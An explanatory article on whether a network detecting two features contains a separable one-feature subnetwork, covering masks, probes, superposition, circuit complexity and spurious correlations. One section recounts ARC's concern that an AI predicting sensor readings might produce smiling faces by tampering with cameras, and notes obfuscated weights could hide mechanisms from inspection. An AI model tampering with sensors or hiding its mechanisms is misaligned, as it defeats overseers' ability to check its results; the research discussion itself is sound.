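# Can a neural network recognise one feature without another, and can a one-feature subnetwork be cut out of it?

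## What does it mean for a two-feature network to contain a one-feature network?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns input numbers, such as the pixels of a photograph, into output numbers, such as a score for "this picture contains a dog". Nobody writes down how the program should do its job. Instead, training adjusts the many numbers inside it to reduce its errors on examples. Many networks detect several properties of their input at once. A network that detects both dogs and cats seems likely to have a smaller network inside it that detects only dogs, since one job seems to take less work than two. Whether it does depends on what "inside", "detects" and "only" mean, and researchers use each of these words in more than one way.

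The question matters partly because classifiers can rely on the wrong cue. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can do well in training by detecting the tube. A hospital would want the disease detector without the tube detector. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained the final layer of a chest X-ray model on 1,152 images in which every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did. They then tested it on four groups of patients, with and without the disease and with and without a drain. Its accuracy in the worst group was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. *RoentMod*, a paper on chest X-ray models, lists other such cues, including the markers that show the patient's left side.

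Developers of language models similarly want to remove hazardous knowledge. They can often suppress it, but according to *RepSelect* (Sondej, 2026), a little further training or a handful of examples in the prompt brings it back, because the usual methods edit internal representations that the hazardous knowledge shares with knowledge worth keeping. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) considers the opposite task, keeping only the knowledge a model needs. A coding assistant has much knowledge it never uses, and a small specialised model would be cheaper to run and perhaps also safer and easier to understand. Some alignment researchers have gone further and proposed finding the part of a powerful, untrusted model that has learned human values and extracting it for separate use. In one version, a second model selects the part. It is rewarded when the selected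 part can learn the wanted task well and other tasks badly, and it is penalised for the part's size.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is made of neurons, also called units. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products and another number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The value a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the layer before. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers.

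Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a well-known network with two hidden neurons that computes XOR ("exactly one of the two inputs is 1"). One extra output, for AND ("both inputs are 1"), turns it into a two-feature network. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the rest is four lines:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- AND = h2
- XOR = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | AND output | XOR output |
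|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The network has seven weights, not counting the bias of −1. Four run from the inputs to the hidden neurons, two from the hidden neurons to the XOR output, and one from h2 to the AND output. AND needs only the two weights into h2 and the one from h2 to the AND output, so it can be cut out as a subnetwork with less than half the weights. XOR needs every weight except the one from h2 to the AND output, because deleting any of those six gives a wrong answer for at least one input.

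The difference arises because a single neuron can compute AND, but a single neuron of the simple kind in use in 1969 cannot compute XOR, as Minsky and Papert proved that year. In the network above, h1 counts how many inputs are 1. The XOR output needs h2 to cancel that count when it reaches two, so the XOR detector contains an AND detector.

A subnetwork is what remains of a trained network after someone removes some of its weights or neurons and leaves the rest unchanged. A mask is a list that marks each removed part with a 0 and each kept part with a 1. With the weights in the order x1→h1, x2→h1, x1→h2, x2→h2, h1→XOR, h2→XOR, h2→AND, the mask for AND is 0011001 and the mask for XOR is 1111110. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) applies the masks for all the weight matrices together, leaves the biases unchanged and does not count them.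 Applying a mask differs from deleting one weight at a time and checking how much performance drops. If two neurons both computed AND and either one were enough, deleting each one separately would suggest that neither mattered.

Ablation means removing a part of a network by setting it to zero, to its average value, or to the value it takes on some other input. The choice can change the result. Suppose an output fires when its value is above 0.5. If h1 is set to zero, the XOR output never fires, which is correct for two of the four inputs. If h1 is set to its average of 1, the XOR output takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −1, so it is correct for three of the four. h1 carries no information about the input in either case.

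In the claim about one-feature networks, a "feature" is a property of the input, such as AND, XOR, "contains a dog" or "is CSS code". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls this the content sense and separates it from the vehicle sense, in which a feature is the thing inside the network that carries the content. In the example, AND is a content and h2 is its vehicle. Much of the research literature uses the vehicle sense, but not consistently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, directions in activation space and components of circuits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that both predicts a concept and has a causal effect on the behaviour tied to it. The two senses would be interchangeable if every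 property had its own neuron, but many networks appear to store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions of activity (superposition).

### Existence, containment and search

The claim that a two-feature network contains a one-feature network can mean only that a smaller network for the one feature exists. This is a claim about the feature, and the trained network matters only as a size for comparison. AND can be computed with three weights. XOR can be computed with five if the inputs can connect directly to the output, since x1 + x2 − 2·h2 always gives the right answer. But no mask can produce that five-weight network from the seven-weight one, because a mask can only delete connections, not add them.

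A stronger reading is that the smaller network is part of the trained one, so that some mask leaves a working detector of A and nothing more. But a working mask does not show that the trained network used that detector, because masking can create one. For example, deleting the weight from x2 to h1 changes the XOR output to x1 − 2·h2, which fires only when x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. The masked network then detects "x1 but not x2", a feature for which the intact network has no dedicated neuron or output.

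This idea differs from two related ones. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) describes the lottery ticket hypothesis, that large networks contain sparse subnetworks that match the original's performance after training on their own from their initial weights. This hypothesis is about what part of a network can learn. The second idea is recovery training, in which an experimenter prunes a network and then trains it further. The result is no longer strictly a subnetwork of the original, because the surviving weights have changed.

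Modularity requires more than a working mask. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, Filan (2024) describes it as different parts of a network operating independently enough for a person to understand each in isolation. A module in this strict sense serves one function, and removing it leaves the others unharmed. The neuron h1 qualifies because only XOR depends on it, but h2 does not. Filan looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak ones outside, then tested whether each group did anything identifiable. Many did, but not all, so a function suggested by the structure of the weights still needs to be tested.

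Finally, the subnetwork has to be findable with a reasonable amount of computation. Seven weights allow 2⁷ = 128 masks, and a person could test every one on all four inputs in an afternoon. The *Sparsity-driven emergence* experiments include networks of 300 units with 194,700 weights. These are tiny by current standards, but the number of possible masks for each has more than 58,000 digits. Testing every mask is infeasible at that size, so every practical method takes shortcuts, and a failed search is rather weak evidence that no such subnetwork exists.

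### Separate outputs and merged outputs

When each feature has its own output, a one-feature detector is in one sense easy to get. In a dog-and-cat network, you can ignore the cat output or delete the weights that feed it. The only real question is how much of the rest of the network can also be removed. In the AND/XOR network, it was four of the seven weights for one feature and one of the seven for the other.

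A network can instead have a single output that fires for either feature. "AND or XOR" is the same as OR, "at least one input is 1", and the same two hidden neurons can compute it as h1 − h2, with six weights. None of the 64 masks for this merged network leaves an output that fires only for AND, or one that fires only for XOR. Removing h1 comes closest. It leaves −h2, which drops to −1 exactly when AND is true, but a mask cannot flip the sign to make the output fire. An experimenter could read AND directly by attaching a new output to h2, but that adds something to the network.

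The neuron h1 can compute OR by itself with three weights, fewer than XOR needs. A network trained only to fire when either feature is present doesn't have to tell the two apart, and the smallest solution may not. For example, a network that fires for "dog or cat" might be responding mostly to fur. There would then be no reason to expect a small dog detector inside it, even though one would still exist among all possible networks.

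### Three senses of "without B"

The six-weight XOR network has no AND output, so it does not report AND. Yet h2 is still there, equal to AND on every input, and the XOR output depends on it. The network represents AND and uses it. The three-weight AND network comes much closer to being without XOR in every sense. It has no XOR output, it makes no use of XOR, and the best possible guess at XOR from h2 is right for three inputs out of four. (Even that much is possible only because AND and XOR are correlated: they are never true together.)

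Larger networks show the same separation between reporting, using and representing a feature. Fel and colleagues distinguish what a model expresses from what it relies on. A model that screens résumés may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising harm, but should not express any. So "without B" can require different changes in different networks, and removing every trace of B from the chatbot would stop it from refusing harmful requests.

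Researchers usually test for representation with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports controlled tests in which probes read a property with high accuracy although the network's task did not need it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but swapping those activations for others did not change the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, though probes recovered little about the count. A May 2026 note by Anthropic in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives an example from a language model asked for the colour of grass. Two features both became active on the word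 "green" and looked alike on inspection. Inhibiting one changed the answer from green to red, while inhibiting the other had no effect.

To show that a network uses a feature, an experimenter has to change something. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends altering the suspected cue while keeping the image's clinical content fixed, and checking whether the prediction changes.

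Showing that a network does not represent B at all is harder, because one probe can miss B where another finds it. Fel and colleagues trained an image model to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs where the background always matched the kind of bird. Ordinary training gave 51.6% accuracy in the worst group. Penalising reliance on the background raised that to between 93 and 97.7%. With some of the penalties, the original background detector still worked almost perfectly, so the model still represented the background but had largely stopped using it. In a related run, they applied an erasure method at the ninth layer. A newly trained linear probe then scored 0.59 at that layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and two layers later linear probes could detect the background again.

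Work on removing knowledge from language models uses a similar scale. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) distinguishes between suppressing an output, weakening the internal representation behind it, and true forgetting, which it defines as behaving like a model that was never trained on the data. That last standard requires a comparison with a model trained from scratch without the data, and the survey describes it as an open problem for large language models.

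### Keeping only A and removing only A

To extract a dog detector from a network, an experimenter keeps whatever dog detection needs and discards the rest. Deleting the detector is a different task, because the experimenter has to make dog detection fail while discarding as little as possible and leaving the network's other abilities intact. Success at one task is only weak evidence of success at the other. For example, if a network holds two copies of a detector, keeping either copy preserves the ability, but an experimenter must find and delete both to remove it.

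The two operations differ even in the AND/XOR network, which has no spare copies. The output values below are for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11.

| Part removed | Weights left | AND output | XOR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Neuron h1 | 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, −2 |
| Neuron h2 | 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 2 |
| Weight from h2 to the AND output | 6 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 |

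Removing h1 destroys XOR and leaves AND intact. Four weights remain, but the one from h2 to the XOR output is no longer useful, and removing it gives the three-weight AND network. Removing h2 destroys AND and also damages XOR, because the XOR output now fires when both inputs are 1. The only way to lose AND and keep XOR is to cut the weight from h2 to the AND output, and the network then still computes AND internally because XOR depends on it.

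Michaud and colleagues found the same problem in small trained networks. They pruned as many neurons as they could while still being able to recover one task with a little more training, but this often partly restored a second task that they had wanted to remove. The overlap between the tasks depended heavily on the random seed, so in some networks of the same design the second task was permanently lost. A clean separation would produce a double dissociation, in which removing one part harms only A and removing another harms only B. No choice of hidden neurons in the AND/XOR network produces one.

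## Must a smaller network for one feature exist?

For separate outputs, part of the answer is short. Write s(A) for the number of weights in the smallest network that detects feature A, and s(A,B) for the number in the smallest network with one output for A and another for B. Then:

max(s(A), s(B)) ≤ s(A,B) ≤ s(A) + s(B)

The left-hand inequality holds because deleting B's output and the weights that feed it from the smallest two-output network leaves a network that still detects A. The smallest network for A therefore cannot be larger than the two-output network, and the same is true for B. The right-hand inequality holds because the smallest network for A and the smallest network for B, placed side by side and sharing only the inputs, form a network that detects both.

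AND and XOR fall between the two extremes. With direct connections from inputs to outputs, AND needs three weights and XOR needs five. A network that computes both needs six rather than eight, because the two can share a hidden neuron. The inequalities are therefore 5 ≤ 6 ≤ 8.

Deleting B's output always removes at least one weight, but the argument doesn't guarantee a larger reduction. XOR alone needs only one weight fewer than XOR and AND together, and it needs just as many hidden neurons. Suppose that the inputs reach the output only through a single hidden neuron. It forms the total p = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, which equals b for the input 00, b + w2 for 01, b + w1 for 10 and b + w1 + w2 for 11. After the ReLU and the output weight, the output can only rise with p or only fall with p. To fire for 01 and 10 but not for 00 and 11, the network would need the values of p for 01 and 10 to be both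 above or both below the values for 00 and 11. This is impossible because each pair of values adds up to 2b + w1 + w2. XOR alone therefore needs two hidden neurons, and two are also enough for XOR and AND together.

### Mass production

Intuitively, a network that detects only one of two features should be able to be much smaller when the features are unrelated. Suppose A is a property of one photograph and B is the same property of a second photograph, so the two features share no inputs. Detecting both would seem to require a network twice as large as detecting one.

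For some functions, a network for one feature needs about as many gates as a network for two. Shannon showed in 1949 that the hardest yes-or-no functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates in a Boolean circuit, which is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates. Uhlig proved in 1974 that about the same number is enough to evaluate any such function on two separate inputs, or on a thousand if n is large enough (described in Kretschmer 2022, *Quantum Mass Production Theorems*).

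In the proof for two inputs, let f be the function, x and y the inputs, and x′ and y′ their remaining bits after the first. Let f0 be what f becomes when the first bit is 0, and f1 what it becomes when the first bit is 1. The proof uses three circuits, one each for g0 = f0, g1 = f0 ⊕ f1 and g2 = f1, where ⊕ means XOR.

| First bits of x and y | f(x) | f(y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | g0(x′) | g1(y′) ⊕ g2(y′) |
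| 0 and 1 | g0(x′) | g2(y′) |
| 1 and 1 | g0(x′) ⊕ g1(x′) | g2(y′) |

(If x starts with 1 and y with 0, they are swapped.) No row uses the same piece twice, so one copy of each piece is enough. Each piece has one input bit fewer than f and needs a circuit about half as large, so the three circuits together are about 1.5 times as large as one for f, rather than twice as large. Splitting on the first k bits gives 2ᵏ + 1 pieces, each needing a circuit about 1/2ᵏ as large as the one for f. With k = 10 and a much larger n, that is 1,025 pieces, compared with 1,024 for a single copy of f. The circuits that compare the first bits and route the inputs add little to the total size, and applying the same method to the pieces extends the result to more inputs.

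For a function this hard, s(A,B) is hardly larger than s(A), even though the two features have no inputs in common. So if B's output is deleted from the smallest joint circuit, the remaining circuit can't be made much smaller while still computing A. The joint circuit also doesn't have one part for A and another for B, because most of its pieces work on x in some cases and on y in others.

This may not matter much for real networks. The hardest functions of 100 bits need about 10²⁸ gates, so anything a network can learn must be far easier, and Uhlig's theorem gives no reason to expect the same saving for easier functions. The theorem also counts gates, and a neuron with real-valued weights can do more than a gate. Kretschmer mentions a less extreme case, multiplying a vector by a fixed n × n table of zeros and ones, with all sums taken modulo 2. For most tables this takes at least on the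 order of n²/log n gates. Fast matrix multiplication can do it for n different vectors with about n^2.38 gates, compared with about n³ for multiplying them one at a time by the standard method. A circuit for just one of those vectors can be much smaller, but by a factor of roughly n^0.38 rather than the expected n.

### One output for either feature

When a single output fires for "A or B", even the left-hand inequality fails. Let A be "contains a dog" and B be "contains no dog". Then "A or B" is always true, so a network with no weights and a constant output of 1 detects it perfectly. A dog detector can be arbitrarily large, and it can't be cut out of a network that has no weights.

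Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses a less artificial case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The Fermat test quickly checks whether a number n is prime. It picks a random number a below n, computes aⁿ, divides by n and checks whether the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a. Most other numbers soon fail, but a few, the Carmichael numbers, also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because its prime factors are all different and because subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 561 − 1 = 560. The Fermat test is therefore a detector that gives the same output for primes and Carmichael numbers.

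Two better tests are the Rabin–Miller test and a randomised form of the AKS test. The Rabin–Miller test also uses smaller powers. For n = 561 and a = 2, the power 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1, just as it would for a prime. Halving the exponent gives 2²⁸⁰, which also leaves 1, and halving it again gives 2¹⁴⁰, which leaves 67. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1, so 561 is not prime. The randomised AKS test compares (a + X)ⁿ with a + Xⁿ, where X is an unknown instead of a number.

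Both tests are more complex than the Fermat test, and neither is a part of it. A program that computes 2⁵⁶⁰ by repeated squaring may well compute 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ on the way, but the Fermat test has no step that compares these values with 1 and −1, and deleting other steps cannot add one. Here the detector for "A or B" is simpler than a detector for A, and getting a detector for A requires building something new.

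Christiano studied this because he worried about AI systems that predict what sensors will show. Such a system might predict smiling faces because people will be happy, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. ARC hoped that for any two sufficiently distinct mechanisms behind the same output, some efficient algorithm can tell them apart. This conjecture is weaker than requiring a subnetwork, since the algorithm need not be part of the original network. Primality testing satisfies it, because the Rabin–Miller test is efficient.

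ARC also wanted the new detector to have a short description once the original is known, for instance as the original with certain parts randomised. Determinants allow something like this. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It can be 0 because each product contains a zero, or because two nonzero products happen to cancel. Recalculating with random numbers in place of the nonzero entries still gives 0 in the first case, but almost certainly not in the second. Christiano knew of no equally simple method for turning the Fermat test into a better one, though he thought one might exist, particularly for the AKS test.

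He put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected sensor tampering. He had no counterexample, but this gave him little comfort. A claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory and several other fields, and nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to make counterexamples easy to search for. Even if a specific detector exists, a learning process might find the merged detector and miss the specific one, just as people had the Fermat test for many years before anyone found a test that Carmichael numbers fail.

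According to ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has managed to turn the hope of detecting good results produced by the wrong mechanism into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Some of ARC's researchers remain optimistic, but the work is mostly on hold.

### More features than neurons

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that identified about twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who ran that study thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Superposition would explain how so many features fit into far fewer neurons.

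An example with three features and two neurons shows how this works. Feature 1 sets the two neurons to (1, 0), feature 2 to (−0.5, 0.87) and feature 3 to (−0.5, −0.87). These pairs are arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart. When several features are active, their arrows add up. We read a feature by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's arrow and adding the two products.

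| Active features | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| 2 and 3 | −1 | 0 | −1, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, every reading is right when no more than two features are active. When all three are active, their arrows cancel, and the network cannot distinguish this from no features being active. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the general condition that the number of features active at once must be much smaller than the number of neurons, which is much smaller than the total number of features.

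Feature 1 can still be detected after neuron 2 is removed, because neuron 1 exceeds 0.25 exactly when feature 1 is active (again with no more than two features active). Feature 2 can't be detected reliably after either neuron is removed. Without neuron 2, features 2 and 3 can't be told apart. Without neuron 1, the detector misses feature 2 when feature 3 is also active, because their opposite effects on neuron 2 cancel. A single neuron with the right weights could detect feature 2, but neither neuron in this network has them.

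The number of features a network can store this way can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, though small details of the design matter a great deal. *The Ball and the Box*, a theoretical paper from October 2026, shows that when a layer has to compute conjunctions of features, setting a single bias at the midpoint can cut the number of features it can handle from m to the fourth root of m, for example from a million to about 32.

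Computing new features from stored ones is harder. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how to compute the AND of every pair among m inputs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 inputs. In their method, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and activates when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of all the neurons whose subsets contain both inputs of a pair approximates the AND of that pair. Other active inputs add noise, but the average stays close to the right answer if few inputs are active at once. The number of neurons then needs to grow only as a power of log m.

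Errors build up when such layers follow one another, so Hänni and colleagues put error-correcting layers between them. They conclude that a deep network with d neurons per layer can imitate sparse Boolean circuits about d^1.5 gates wide. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that the argument is a proof sketch with draft supporting material.

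Adler and Shavit proved a limit in the other direction, a minimum size for any network design that can compute any chosen list of ANDs, with the choice recorded in the weights. With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 possible pairs, so specifying one pair takes about 19 bits, and the weights must hold about 19,000 bits to specify a list of 1,000 ANDs. If each weight holds one bit and the weights form a square table with one row per neuron, the network needs at least 138 neurons. In general, m′ output features need on the order of m′·log m′ parameters and √(m′·log m′) neurons. Ignoring constants, a million features need about 4,500 neurons if the network has to compute them and about 20 if it only has to store them. Adler and Shavit also built a network that comes close to the limit, with about √m′·log m′ neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes this higher capacity to the use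 of a threshold after every stage.

The 138 neurons are consistent with the much smaller number that Hänni and colleagues need for all 499,500 pairs, because the two results count different things. In the one-layer method of Hänni and colleagues, each input arrives on its own connection, and the neuron count leaves out the averaging that reads out an AND. Computing every pair is also a single fixed task, so the weights do not have to record which pairs were chosen. Adler and Shavit require both the inputs and the chosen outputs to be in superposition, which is closer to a layer in the middle of a real network. Their results cover only yes-or-no features, the network they construct grows exponentially with the number of features active at once, and their lower bound is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter.

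For simple features like these, a much smaller one-feature network exists, since the AND of two inputs needs only three weights. This is the opposite of Uhlig's case, where computing one copy of the function takes nearly as large a circuit as computing many. But dropping one output from a list of a thousand lowers the bound by only about 19 bits, so a joint network near that bound can shrink only slightly when one feature is removed.

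Adler and Shavit's construction also shows why a mask may fail to find the small network. It gives each AND its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and both inputs of that AND feed the channel. On paper, the construction starts with large tables of weights in which every feature has its own row or column. Multiplying these tables gives the small tables that the network uses, where a single weight is a sum of contributions from many features. A mask can only keep or delete a whole weight, so it cannot keep one feature's contribution and delete the rest.

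Training may or may not produce networks like this. Shi and colleagues report signs of output channels in small networks trained on ANDs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a small model trained on the all-pairs task. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 separate inputs. Under the usual squared error, the network handled only half of the inputs. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, which penalizes large mistakes more, it handled all 100. The network then used 5 to 7 neurons for each input and each neuron for 10 to 12 inputs, so removing the neurons behind one input would affect dozens of others.

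Features can also be readable in a network that never learned them. Hänni and colleagues proved that one can read out the AND of any pair of sparse inputs from a wide enough layer with random weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that a successful AND probe may detect a function that is available even in random activations. A one-feature detector built on such a readout would work, but it would not be part of anything the network does.

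### The cost of searching

Even when a small subnetwork exists, finding the smallest one may be infeasible. Suppose that each hidden neuron fires for some of the test inputs, and that the output fires whenever any hidden neuron does. To find the smallest subnetwork that still fires for every test input, you have to choose the fewest neurons that together respond to all the inputs. This is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Every known algorithm that always finds the smallest set can take impractically long when there are many neurons and inputs, and most experts believe that no fast algorithm exists.

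Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many searches of this kind in multilayer perceptrons, the plain layered networks in the examples above. In some versions, the subnetwork must preserve the output on one given input, and in others it must do so on every input. They proved that basic versions are intractable and that accepting an approximate answer does not generally make them tractable. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are more complicated, so there is little reason to expect these searches to be easier there.

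These results describe the worst case. To prove that a search is hard, a theorist typically takes a problem already known to be hard and builds a network around it, and there is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a network. Adolfi and colleagues describe the field's working assumption, the circuit hypothesis, as the idea that networks might implement their capabilities through small circuits. If a feature depends on a few strong connections, a crude search may find them quickly.

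An experimenter also rarely needs the smallest subnetwork. In the interpreter problem, you can keep hiring whoever speaks the most languages not yet covered. With 1,000 languages, this never takes more than about eight times the minimum number of people, and it often takes far fewer. For neural networks, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes automated circuit discovery that also comes with some guarantees.

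Still, nothing here proves that trained networks are easy cases, and someone could deliberately make a network hard to search. Most cryptographers believe that anyone can rewrite a program so that its code reveals nothing to an efficient observer beyond what the program does. ARC points out that the same would apply to the weights of a neural network. Even if such a network had been built from two separate detectors, nobody could find them by studying the finished weights. ARC proposes getting around this by watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it forms.

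## Can a network be trained on one feature and not the other?

Instead of searching a trained network for a dog detector, we could train one directly on photographs labelled for dogs but not for cats. How well this works depends on how the two features are related, both in the training data and in the way a network computes them.

### When the features vary independently

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of simple objects whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained two standard image networks to name one of these properties, then trained linear probes to read all three from the networks' upper layers. Training a network to name a property made that property easier to read, unless the probes could already read it perfectly. It made the other two harder to read, but the probes still did better than chance, which was one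 in seven.

Probes could decode all three properties even from networks with random weights, so the trained networks didn't have to learn the unlabelled ones. In one of these random-weight networks, probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Random weights scramble the input but keep most of its information, and training on shape presumably removes colour information only to the extent that this helps the network recognise shape.

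More recent work suggests the same. *IRIS* (2026) found that a linear readout could recover the orientation of striped patterns from vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, even in layers where orientation no longer organised the activations. *Readout Representation* (2025) recovered fine details of the input from features that mainly reflect its category.

So training on A alone gives a network that recognises A. Training does little to make the network use B, which doesn't help predict the labels, but the network usually still represents B. That is good enough for the chest X-ray classifier, but not for removing hazardous knowledge.

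Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network to identify two features, one easy and one hard. Its patterns of activity closely resembled those of a network trained only on the easy feature, even though it identified the hard one too. So comparing the overall activity of two networks is a poor way to tell whether one of them contains a second detector.

### When they usually occur together

In real data, features are often correlated. Waterbirds, a standard test set, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water, and 95% of the training images show landbirds on land or waterbirds on water. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to tell landbirds from waterbirds on this set and on variants of it. They measured accuracy in the worst group, meaning the combination of bird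 and background with the lowest accuracy, both with the usual backgrounds and with plain grey ones.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the last row did worse than chance on its worst group, but it recognised birds about as well as the others in images without backgrounds. It had learned to detect birds well, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

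Kirichenko and colleagues therefore replaced the last layer with one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% in their main Waterbirds test. Average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, since the background is a useful clue when it usually matches the bird. Other researchers have used masks alone, with no new weights, to look for unbiased subnetworks in biased classifiers.

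These networks had already learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so the bird detector may have come from there. But Kirichenko and colleagues found the same thing in networks that started from random weights. They trained these on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and something harder to recognise below. When the two halves always matched in training, the networks relied entirely on the digit and scored 0% in the worst group. A probe could still identify the lower half accurately when that half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it showed a car or a truck. When the halves matched in only 99% of the training images, the probe could identify the cars and trucks too.

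Retraining the last layer has limits. When images combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, an ordinary ImageNet network classified them by shape only 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without the usual textures raised this to 34%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it could improve results for the worst-performing group but left the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the gains come mainly from a better balance of groups in the retraining set. When that set was as unbalanced as the original training set, retraining did no better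 than ordinary training. The method also needs labelled examples in which one feature appears without the other.

### When they always occur together

Suppose that every training photograph shows either a cow on grass, labelled 0, or a camel on sand, labelled 1. At least four classifiers fit these labels perfectly:

| Photograph | Label | Camel | Sand | Camel and sand | Camel or sand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
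| Cow on grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camel on sand | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camel on grass | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cow on sand | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No amount of similar data can show which feature the labeller had in mind. The network will still give some answer for a cow on sand, and it tends to rely on whichever feature is easier to learn.

When Hermann and Lampinen made shape and colour perfectly correlated, their networks represented colour much better than shape. When shape and texture were correlated, the networks represented shape better. In both cases, the better-represented feature was the one that probes could decode more easily before training, and the other feature sometimes became harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network.

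A network can rely more on an easy feature than a harder one even when the easy feature is less reliable. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 bits. The first 16 bits carried a feature that a single layer can detect, and the other 16 carried one that requires an XOR. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy one even when the easy one matched it only 80% of the time.

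Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain such choices by adding the length of the rule to the length of whatever else is needed to reconstruct the labels. The rule with the shorter total is preferred. Suppose the sand rule takes 10 bits to describe and gives the right label for 90% of photographs, while the camel rule takes 200 bits and is always right. Recording the sand rule's exceptions takes about 0.47 bits per photograph. With 100 photographs, the sand rule needs 57 bits in total and is preferred. With 1,000 it needs 479, so the camel rule is preferred. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on partly synthetic data moved from simple to complex features in the same order as an ideal compressor. But if sand and camels always go together, there are no exceptions to record, so the sand rule's total stays at 10 bits and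 adding more photographs doesn't favour the camel rule.

### Which features language models follow

In 2026, researchers measured this tendency for 37 features of text, mostly using the small language model Qwen3-1.7B. In one contest, they trained it to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code, which it sorted by language. They ran 1,326 contests, two for each of 663 pairs of features, with the correlation reversed in the second. They trained the classifiers both by fine-tuning (further training of the whole model) and by fitting a linear probe to its activations.

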